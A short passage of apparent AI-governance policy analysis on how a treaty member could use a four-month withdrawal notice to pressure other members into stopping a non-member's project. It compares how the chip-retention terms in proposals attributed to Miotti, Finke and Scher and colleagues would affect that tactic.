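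A member could also use its notice of withdrawal to make the other members act. It would say it will leave in four months unless they help stop the non-member's project, and it would cancel the notice if the project ended. This would give the others a deadline and a strong reason to take the threat seriously. For this to work, the member must keep its chips until the deadline. Miotti's and Finke's terms would allow that, but Scher and colleagues' would not. The member must also be willing to leave if the others do nothing, even if it believes a second project would make everyone less safe.
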